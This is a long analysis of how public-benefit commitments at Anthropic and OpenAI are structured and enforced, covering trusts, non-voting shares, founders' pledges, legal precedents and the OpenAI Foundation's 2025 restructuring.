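Suppose the trust wants Anthropic to give the public $10 billion a year. The trustees don't have that money, and their Class T shares would receive nothing if Anthropic paid a dividend. They would have to elect directors who favour the payment, and all four of those directors would have to vote for it if the other three board members were opposed. The board could probably make the gift without asking stockholders, since American law generally leaves corporate giving to directors.

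Those four directors would face a strong argument against paying. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, cash flow in the first half of the year was only $3.9 billion. A promise of 10% of that cash flow would have produced $390 million. Class T sets no date for payment, so the directors could put it off every year, sincerely believing that the public will get more if Anthropic invests everything now and pays later.

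Delaware would let stockholders who objected to a gift sue if they held at least $2 million in stock, which is only about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. They would probably lose, but the trust has no similar way to sue a board that gives too little, and its remedy is to replace directors.

The trust may be most useful for protecting a payment that Anthropic has already committed to make. Four directors can refuse to cancel the payment, turn down a buyer who would cancel it, and reject contracts that drain the company's profits, as long as they vote together. If one defected, the other side would have a four-to-three majority.

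The trustees can also make it harder for Anthropic to back away from a promise unnoticed. Delaware law would let the company keep its public benefit reports private, but it says in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it will publish one every year. One of the five chapters in that report is about sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the report ends with commentary from the trust. Trustees who thought the company was falling behind on a promise could say so there, where investors, employees and journalists would read it.

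The trustees cannot enforce the largest promise by people at Anthropic, each co-founder's pledge to give away 80% of their equity, because the shares belong to the founders until they donate them. At 240 million shares each and $83 a share, the pledges come to nearly $16 billion per founder and about $112 billion in total. Because of Class F, the founders would keep their control after donating, and they may also keep some of the votes attached to the donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

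Anthropic has put about 5% of its equity into a Public Benefit Fund. Unlike the trust, the fund has something of value to distribute, but its shares have no voting rights.

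## Profit rights without votes

The fund in design A owns 10% of a $1 trillion company in non-voting shares. It collects its part of any dividend or sale price and can sell its shares, but it cannot vote on directors or mergers.

Investors don't seem to mind the missing vote much while a company is doing well. Google created non-voting Class C shares in 2014, after settling a lawsuit by promising to compensate their holders if the shares traded too far below the voting ones in their first year. The gap was small, and Google paid about $522 million, well under 1% of the shares' value. But a fund that has to last for decades needs protection mainly when the controllers turn hostile, and a share price in a good year is a poor guide to how much the missing vote would matter then.

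### How value leaks away

The examples below are invented. Suppose the company in design A has 10 billion shares worth $100 each, and the fund owns 1 billion of them.

| What the controllers do | Example | Fund's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep profits and waste them | Spend $50 billion on a project worth $30 billion | $2 billion |
| Overpay their own affiliate | Pay $10 billion too much for computing power every year, discounted at 10% | $10 billion |
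| Transfer an asset cheaply | Sell the affiliate a model worth $200 billion for $120 billion | $8 billion |
| Issue cheap shares | Sell themselves 2.5 billion new shares at $60 each | $8 billion |

The last row shows why a falling percentage is not in itself a loss. If the company sold the 2.5 billion new shares at $100, the fund would go from 10% to 8% of a larger company, and its shares would still be worth $100 billion. At $60, the company would raise only $150 billion and be worth $1,150 billion, or $92 for each of its 12.5 billion shares.

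The loss from withheld dividends is harder to measure. If the board reinvests the $50 billion well, the fund loses nothing on paper, but the public still receives no money. Mowshowitz expects no dividends from Anthropic. Courts rarely order companies to pay them. The best-known exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), in which the Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of Ford, persuaded Michigan's Supreme Court to order a dividend of about $19 million. Henry Ford had more or less admitted that he was holding back profits to cut car prices and employ more people, so the Dodges were opposing something like a sharing commitment. A controller who says instead that the company needs the money for computing power would almost certainly win.

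### Protections for holders without votes

Delaware law gives even non-voting shares a *class vote*, a separate vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change their special rights. Non-voting shareholders of Fox and Snap wanted a class vote on amendments that shielded the companies' officers from some lawsuits. The amendments weakened the shareholders' position, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because the right to sue was not special to their class. A merger can also change a class's rights without a class vote, unless the charter specifically covers mergers.

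Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also shares its class vote with the other holders of Class N shares, including Amazon and Google, which own far more of them. If those two agreed to a change that hurt the fund, the fund could not stop it. A separate class for the public's shares would easily solve this.

American law generally lets controlling shareholders sell their shares at a premium that other shareholders don't receive. A charter can require the same price for every class, but someone has to defend that clause when a buyer makes an offer. Delphi Financial, an insurer, had such a clause in its charter. When a Japanese company sought to buy Delphi in 2011, the founder demanded more for his high-vote shares anyway, and the deal gave him $53.875 a share against $44.875 for everyone else. A Delaware judge thought the other shareholders would probably win their case, but let the vote on the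 deal go ahead. They approved the deal and the charter amendment it required, and later settled their lawsuit for $49 million. A public fund relying on such a clause would need its own veto over any change to it.

*Redemption rights* let a holder make the company buy back its shares. They would give a fund cash without a dividend, but only if the company can afford it. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks*, investors in a software firm had the right to redeem shares for about $67 million, but the firm had paid only about $4 million. The Delaware courts held in 2010 and 2011 that it did not have to pay money it couldn't lawfully spare. Redemption matters less once a company is listed, because a fund can sell on the market. At Anthropic, Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the buyer doesn't pay less for lack of a vote.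 The fund still couldn't sell quickly, since it holds three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking public offering.

A fund also needs to see the contracts that might move profit out of the company. Anthropic published many of its supply and financing agreements when it listed, but Rijo reports that it blacked out the price of the chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to redact such terms, but an outside shareholder then can't check whether Anthropic pays a fair price for computing power, its largest cost. A fund could ask for the unredacted contracts, or for an auditor to read them and report only whether the terms look fair.

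Some non-voting shares gain votes after a specified event. The New York Stock Exchange expects listed preferred shares to gain the right to elect at least two directors after the company misses the equivalent of six quarterly dividends. The US Treasury negotiated a similar right when it bought non-voting preferred shares in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, and it later appointed directors at several banks that had stopped paying. This kind of trigger would suit a sharing commitment well, because a missed payment is easy to prove. But two directors on a board of nine can only question decisions and vote against them, and the other seven can outvote them.

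People seeking control can also avoid a trigger that would give non-voting shares votes. Canadian Tire's non-voting shares would gain votes if a bidder bought a majority of the voting shares. In 1986 a group of the company's dealers bid for just 49% of the voting shares, at roughly ten times the price of the non-voting shares. Together with the voting shares they already owned, this would have given them control without setting off the trigger. The non-voting shareholders therefore depended on Ontario's securities regulator, which blocked the bid as abusive.

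A non-voting shareholder can sue directors or a controller for breach of duty, but Delaware made this harder in 2025. Most deals between a company and its controller now avoid close court review if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. The controller's votes elected those directors, and the fund cannot vote in the shareholder approval. A lawsuit is also slow and comes after the loss has happened.

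Companies that knowingly buy non-voting shares tend not to rely on the shares alone. Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares when Anthropic listed. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts setting out when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. A sharing commitment could similarly turn any missed payment to the public into a debt at a penalty rate. Creditors get paid before shareholders, a priority that none of the other protections can offer.

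### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund on 18 October, a month before the listing. Anthropic gave the fund 846.8 million Class N shares, equal to 5% of all shares on 30 June, including shares that employees and others had a right to receive. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) values the stake at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Anthropic has issued many shares since June, so the fund now holds about 4.7%, based on an estimated total of 18 billion shares.

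Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which press reports put at the offer price of $83 a share. The first step would then come at $124.50. It isn't clear whether each later step is another 50% of the baseline or 50% above the previous step. If the share price tripled to $249, the board could add 8% under the first reading, with four steps passed, or 4% under the second, with two. For a company worth $4.5 trillion, the difference would be $180 billion.

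The public's fraction increases as the company succeeds, as in the rising brackets of the Windfall Clause. But the company would owe the money under the Windfall Clause, whereas here the board can decline. At the first step, directors would be deciding whether to set aside about $45 billion at the other shareholders' expense, so the outcome depends on who elected them.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the plan for the initial 5% needed stockholder approval. Three days later the company was still seeking that approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg, writing about the filing of 26 October, treats the transfer as done. Stockholders therefore probably approved it in between, when the company was still private and its insiders and early backers held the votes.

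The fund's legal form is a more serious problem than its lack of votes. It is a limited liability company (LLC), and Anthropic owns all of it. Delaware law bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary corporation, and a court would probably treat an LLC the same way, so the fund would have had little chance of voting even with Class A shares. An LLC's owner also normally controls it. Unless the fund's own rules prevent this, Anthropic can choose who runs the fund, decide what it gives and when, or take the shares back.

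As of late November, Anthropic had not said who would decide on gifts or when they would begin, though Canelakes reports that the company promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months. For now, Anthropic's board presumably has the power to decide, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. The public's position is therefore closer to design B than design A, because it holds no shares of its own and relies on directors to hand over the money.

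| | Fund owned by Anthropic | Independent charity with the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the gifts | Whoever Anthropic puts in charge | The charity's own trustees |
| Can the company take the shares back? | Yes, unless the fund's rules forbid it | No |
| What happens if someone buys the company | The buyer gets the fund too | The charity receives its part of the price |
| Who can sue if the public gets nothing | Nobody outside, as far as anyone has disclosed | A state attorney general can sue the trustees |

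The arrangement in the third row could cost the public a great deal if the company is sold. Merger agreements often cancel the shares that a target company or its subsidiaries hold in the target, without paying for them. If this happened in a sale for $1,500 billion, the other shareholders would split the entire price, whereas an independent charity with 4.7% would receive about $70 billion.

If the board emptied the fund, Anthropic's stockholders could sue and try to argue that it had failed to balance the public benefit against their own interests, but winning would make them poorer. Anthropic has also described the fund to investors in its listing documents, and it risks trouble with regulators if it doesn't do what it said there. But disclosure rules protect investors from being misled and wouldn't oblige Anthropic to give anything away.

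There are decent reasons for using an LLC. Anthropic says it wants to be able to switch between forms of giving, including direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. An ordinary private foundation might have had to sell much of the fund's 5% stake within several years, because American tax law generally bars such foundations from keeping more than a small stake in a company whose insiders hold most of the votes. On the other hand, a private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year, or about $3.7 billion on the fund's current holding, while the LLC has no minimum.

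Anthropic could keep most of this flexibility and still give up the power to change its mind. It could adopt a rule that the fund's shares can go only to the public, and give an independent body the right to enforce it. Or the fund could give shares to independent charities in stages. Those charities would generally receive voting Class A shares, because Class N shares convert when transferred to an unaffiliated party. The charities would own the shares outright, but even if they received all of the fund's shares, they would together have around 3% of the general vote, which is too little to influence much.

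### The founders' pledges

The co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are worth about $112 billion, considerably more than the fund, but they are legally even weaker. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. A founder can withdraw the pledge at any time, and if a founder dies before fulfilling it, the pledge does not bind the heirs.

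The founders couldn't have given away much of this stock yet because their shares are locked up for as long as a year after the listing, although some may be released after about six months. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that they may later give through charities, private foundations or *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity whose donors recommend the grants. A gift to a donor-advised fund is final, so it would resolve the concern about revocation. But these funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could sit there for decades.

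Employees have made pledges too. About half take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the match would add $53 billion. Many of these employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

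Anthropic puts the shares committed to public benefit at roughly 20% of the company. About two-thirds of that is the fund and the founders' pledges, which a board or seven individuals could still reverse.

Keeping the pledges would also weaken the founders' incentive to protect the company's value. They now own about 9% of the profits, so under the formula for controllers in the second section they would tolerate up to about $10 of lost value for an extra $1 of private benefit. After giving away 80% they would own about 2%, and the limit would rise to about $52. Because of Class F, their votes would not fall in proportion. I doubt this makes the founders dangerous, since people who give away $112 billion are presumably not trying to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, and the trust's directors stand in the way. Still, judging by the formula, a gift should transfer votes as well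 as money, and this one would transfer very few votes.

### Charities that own shares but don't vote them

Two charities already hold Anthropic shares without controlling the votes. Rijo reports that each has given Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, an *irrevocable proxy*, which lets him vote its shares and which the charity cannot withdraw. The charities keep the shares' economic value.

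Delaware law allows a proxy to be irrevocable only if its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. This requirement is not hard to meet. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), a Delaware judge held that a chief executive's interest in running the company was enough.

Class F already guarantees the founders a majority of the general vote, so the proxies add little there. They could matter more in a dispute over the trust. One possible reading of an unconfirmed figure is that an override needs 85% of the Class A votes alone. If so, the founders have slightly too few votes to block one, and a modest number of charity votes might make up the difference. The proxies would then help protect the trust for as long as Amodei supported it. The charities would have no say either way, even if they thought the company was breaking its promises to the public.

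### A charity's share of bank profits

The Lloyds TSB Foundation for Scotland was an independent body with a clear right to a bank's profits but almost no votes. It was one of four charities dating from the 1986 stock market listing of the British bank TSB, which together were entitled to 1% of the bank's pre-tax profits. After TSB merged with Lloyds, a 1997 deed gave the Scottish foundation 0.1946% of the group's average pre-tax profits over three years or £38,920, whichever was greater.

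The charities also held *limited voting shares* in the bank. These paid no dividends and carried votes only on a few matters, such as a winding-up, a very large acquisition or a change to their own rights. They would have become ordinary shares if someone bid for more than half of the bank.

In January 2009, during the financial crisis, Lloyds took over its failing rival HBOS for much less than the book value of HBOS's net assets. Accounting rules required Lloyds to record the difference, about £11.2 billion, as a gain. Its 2009 accounts therefore showed a pre-tax profit of about £1 billion rather than a loss of about £10 billion.

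The deed defined profit as the group profit before taxation shown in the audited accounts. On that reading, Lloyds owed the foundation about £3.5 million. Lloyds argued that the gain was not the kind of profit the deed was meant to cover, so it owed only the minimum of £38,920.

The judge who first heard the case in Scotland agreed with Lloyds, but the appeal court in Edinburgh agreed with the foundation. In January 2013 the UK Supreme Court unanimously found for Lloyds. When the parties signed the deed in 1997, the law did not allow a company to count an unrealised gain like this in its profit and loss account. The court held that they could not have meant to include it, whatever later accounting rules required.

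The ruling seems fair on its facts, since Lloyds had just been through a disaster and had no real profit to share. It is still a warning to anyone drafting a promise due in 2060. The definition of profit looked exact in 1997, but it was out of date twelve years later, and the dispute over its meaning went through three courts. New accounting rules could just as easily reduce an AI company's reported profits in a very good year. A deed could name an independent accountant to adjust the formula when the rules change, which would cost less than litigation.

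The deed also gave Lloyds a simpler way to end the payments, which was to give nine years' notice. Lloyds gave that notice after the foundation refused to accept a smaller share of profits. The foundation had no votes, so it could not replace the directors who made that decision. It could still go to court in its own name, whereas nobody can go to court on behalf of the people Anthropic's fund is supposed to help.

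### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. It funded the purchase with grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The shares are ordinary voting shares, but the government promised to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also took no board seat and no special information rights.

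A shareholder that promises always to vote with the board still affects elections. If it holds 9.9% of the votes, anyone who wants to replace the directors needs about 55.5% of the remaining votes. They would need only a simple majority of those votes if the holder had non-voting shares or used *mirrored voting*, in which its votes divide in the same proportion as everyone else's. A public fund that wants to stay out of company politics should probably choose one of those, because a promise to back the board helps incumbents, including any who later decide to stop paying the public.

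A more useful feature of the Intel deal is the government's *warrants*, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price, in this case about another 5% of Intel at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. If that happened when the shares stood at $30, the government would gain roughly $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants thus penalize one particular transfer of assets without requiring a vote or lawsuit. An AI company could give a public fund similar warrants that the fund could use if the company moved its best models or its research staff to an affiliate.

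A formally passive stake is also a poor guide to how much influence a government has. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government would have to sell shares to get cash for taxpayers.

### Should a public AI fund have votes?

Proposals for public funds to hold equity in AI companies have multiplied, including Sam Altman's for 5% stakes and Senator Bernie Sanders's for 50%. Sanders's plan of 1 June 2026 would use a sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, had already proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen.

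The voting terms of these stakes matter as much as their size, though public debate has centred on size. Non-voting shares answer the most common objection, that politicians would use public ownership to run the companies. A government with no votes can't install a friendly director or block a merger to win a favour. Non-voting shares also make the fund easier for founders to accept, since they don't threaten founders' control.

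At 5%, the drawbacks look manageable. The fund would own the same kind of claim as many private investors, who have good lawyers and strong reasons to object if controllers take value out of the company for themselves. If the fund holds the same class of shares, it would benefit from those investors' lawsuits without paying for them.

A non-voting fund that held 50% of a company would change the controllers' incentives. Suppose Meta issued enough new non-voting shares to give the public half of the company. Mark Zuckerberg's share of the profits would fall from about 13.5% to 6.75%, but he would keep all of his votes. The most value he would give up for an extra $1 of private benefit would rise from about $6.40 to about $13.80, and the public would bear half of every such loss. A fund that large would need real powers over affiliate contracts and new shares, or at least votes that take effect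 when payments stop. Each added power would bring the fund closer to the government control that non-voting shares were meant to avoid.

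## Votes and profits in one body: the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that chooses every director of the company behind ChatGPT and owns a large block of its shares. Like Anthropic's trust, it has the power to choose directors, but it also has something of value to give away. Until October 2025, it held an uncapped claim on OpenAI's profits, which its board agreed to exchange for ordinary shares. This makes OpenAI a rare test of how a body with both voting control and economic rights treats a promise to the public.

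### The 2019 profit caps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above that. Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, cites a cap of 100 times the investment. He also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote in 2019 that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

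For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit got the remaining $500 million. If it would have paid $800 million, the investor received all of it.

The nonprofit's ordinary stake was reportedly about 2% in 2023, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which was signed by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups. Like the Windfall Clause, the caps would have given the public very little unless the company did extraordinarily well. Once the caps were reached, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar, whereas the top rate in the Windfall Clause is 50%.

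### What changed in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would run itself, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are all of humanity. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after pressure from both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

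On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became a PBC called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The caps disappeared and all owners received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

The foundation also received a warrant for more shares. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation gets. OpenAI has not said how many shares it could be, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) warned investors that they therefore could not work out how much the warrant would dilute their stakes.

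The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, OpenAI's Class N. (Anthropic's Class N is the opposite, with profits and no votes.) The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI's Class N also works like a golden share. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, change its mission, issue more of OpenAI's Class N shares, or take several other steps that could weaken the foundation's control.

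The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This rule does not cover a sharing commitment, so when the directors decide whether to pay a dividend or make a gift to the public, they have only the ordinary duties of PBC directors.

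### The foundation's stake today

A tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares, apparently the warrant, worth another $26.8 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from The New York Times.

OpenAI has since sold new shares, raising $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*. If the foundation still had 26% before that round and bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. That fits the September estimate of "close to $200 billion" from Not For Private Gain (2026).

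OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 but said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while". Anthropic rewrote its share classes when it listed. OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to weaken its Class N shares in the same way, and the foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The notice would give the attorney general enough time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

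### Can other shareholders remove the directors?

The only power that OpenAI's shareholders other than the foundation have over the board is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, and the foundation alone would choose the replacements.

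This power is hard to use because the foundation's ordinary shares count in the vote. The table assumes that every ordinary share has one vote and that the foundation opposes the removal.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Support needed among all other votes |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 85% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

At present, a removal would almost certainly need Microsoft's support as well. But the foundation will probably have to sell shares to pay for its grants, since OpenAI loses money and is unlikely to pay dividends soon. Each sale makes its directors a little easier to remove. The foundation's profit rights therefore help protect its control, a protection Anthropic's trust lacks because it has no shares of this kind.

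### Why OpenAI wanted to drop the caps

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed capital. According to Obsolete, the company told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. But that objection is about control, which the nonprofit kept, and it gives less reason to remove the caps. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money.

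The arithmetic supports Zingales on recent investors. Someone who bought shares at the $852 billion valuation would reach a 100-fold cap only if OpenAI were worth about $85 trillion, not far below the world's yearly output, so the cap would cost them almost nothing. Someone who invested when the company was worth $1 billion would reach it at $100 billion, ignoring dilution. If all the caps had been 100-fold, removing them would mainly have benefited the earliest investors. Lower caps on later investors would have been a more serious obstacle, but OpenAI has not published the details.

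Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued for simplicity. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition makes enormous profits less likely, so a claim on them is worth less, but investors would also gain less from removing the caps. Lovely asks why anyone would fight so hard to remove limits they never expected to reach.

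A better argument for the exchange is that the old claim might have paid nothing for decades, whereas the foundation can sell its new shares or borrow against them long before OpenAI makes a large profit. The nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that the new stake lets the foundation spend money sooner.

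### When each claim pays more

Suppose that investors and employees could together receive at most *C* under the old caps, and that the company is eventually worth *V*. Once they have reached their caps, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C*. Under the new arrangement it gets 26% of *V*, leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution. The old claim is worth more if

*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*

which means that *V* must be greater than *C*/0.74.

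As an invented example, suppose investors put in $50 billion with an average cap of 20 times their investment, so *C* is $1 trillion. The nonprofit also has 2% of the company until the others reach their caps.

| Company's value | Old claim | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
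| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would close only part of the gap. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. Even an extra $500 billion would bring the new claim to $1.8 trillion, less than half of what the old one would pay in this example.

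But the result depends heavily on *C*. If the caps added up to $5 trillion, the old claim would be worth more only above about $6.8 trillion. If they started at $1 trillion and rose by 20% a year, they would reach about $15 trillion after 15 years, and that threshold would be nearly $21 trillion.

The exchange could therefore have been a bad one even if OpenAI is right that the new claim is worth more in most likely outcomes. In the example with *C* at $1 trillion, suppose the company ends up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The old claim has the higher average value if the chance of the larger outcome is more than about 3.6%. If that chance were 5%, a nonprofit that accepted the shares would come out ahead 19 times in 20 but would still give up more than it received on average.

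An average may also be the wrong measure for a sharing commitment, because the public would most need the money if AI companies came to own a large part of the economy. Lovely uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. A 26% stake would then be worth about $8 trillion, or nearly $1,000 for every person alive. The old claim would have paid more than $3,500 per person if the caps had totalled $1 trillion. The exchange therefore provides less money in the outcome that sharing commitments are meant for, and more in outcomes where an ordinary large charity would be enough.

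### Was the price fair?

Not For Private Gain says the public loses from the exchange unless the shares and warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, which it thinks unlikely. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz went further and argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. He argued in part that control alone should be worth 20% to 40% of the shares, but that argument looks weaker now because the foundation kept the right to choose the directors. The more serious complaint is about the value of the profits above the caps.

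Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the terms of the caps and the warrant. The foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the deal unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it, and California's agreed not to object on several conditions, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. These checks provide some assurance, but none of the advisers' calculations is public. Elon Musk's lawsuit to undo the conversion did not settle the matter either, because the judge dismissed it in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed too late.

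The foundation did get a larger stake than early reports suggested. In January 2025 the press put its future stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. Lovely attributes the rise to $130 billion entirely to OpenAI's higher valuation, but the foundation's 26% is also a larger share of the company than those reports implied.

### One board on both sides of the deal

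The greater problem is that almost the same people, including Altman, had to negotiate the best price for the nonprofit and make the company attractive to investors. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board.

If a separate charity had held the claim on profits above the caps, OpenAI would have had to buy it out. The charity could have hired its own valuers, asked for half the company and refused to sell if OpenAI did not agree. The nonprofit's board was also legally free to refuse, but its members would have been obstructing a company they were running themselves.

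The foundation's board and the company's board still largely overlap. California's agreement required a second foundation director to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. As of September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Even with two separate directors on a foundation board of ten, the eight who serve on both boards could outvote them.

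Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Kolter testified in 2026 that the safety committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases and met no resistance. But delaying a product is a much smaller imposition than taking hundreds of billions of dollars from fellow shareholders.

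The company has also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). A majority of the foundation's board could get around this by first replacing company directors who disagreed, but that would take longer, and most of them would be removing their own colleagues from the company's board.

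### Does a stake make the guardian favour growth?

A guardian that owns shares in the company it oversees loses money when its caution lowers the company's value. If the safety committee delays a model and OpenAI loses $10 billion of value, the foundation's 22% stake falls by $2.2 billion, more than 50 times what the foundation gave away in 2025. Anthropic's trust would lose no money from the same decision.

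Not For Private Gain objects to the warrant in particular, because a tenfold target with a deadline could tempt the foundation to choose speed over safety. The worry is reasonable but probably overstated, because OpenAI says the warrant depends on the share price when it expires, around 2040. A few months' delay for safety in 2027 should matter little by then.

The old claim rewarded gambling more than ordinary shares do. If *C* is $1 trillion, the old claim pays $20 billion when the company is certain to be worth $1 trillion, but an average of $500 billion when the company has an even chance of being worth $2 trillion or nothing. A 26% stake pays an average of $260 billion in both cases. But investors who had reached their caps had no reason to push for further growth, whereas now every owner gains from it, however large OpenAI becomes.

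Growth mostly helps a sharing commitment, because the public's shares rise with everyone else's. The risk is that the foundation keeps postponing its giving. Its stake gained roughly $60 billion between October 2025 and March 2026, and a board that expects further gains can always argue for giving the money away later. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing, adds that over the following year it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is a large increase but only about 0.5% of the foundation's assets, and the 5% minimum payout for private foundations does not apply to it.

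Holding both voting and economic rights ought to help the foundation give. It can start without a dividend or anyone's goodwill because it owns shares that it can sell. If it gives slowly, the cause is its own choice or the difficulty of selling unlisted shares, and a listing would largely remove that difficulty.

### Whose costs does the foundation pay?

When one body holds both rights, money can also flow in an unusual direction, from the charity to the company it controls. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay their share from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid too, the foundation spent the public's money on an expense that its fellow shareholders would have shared.

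A much larger case could follow from OpenAI's idea of giving the US government 5% of the company. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones. New shares would dilute every owner by the same proportion, and the foundation would bear about 22% of the cost. If the foundation gave its own shares instead, it would bear the full cost, and its stake would drop to around 17%. Directors who sit on both boards would have an obvious reason to prefer using the foundation's shares.

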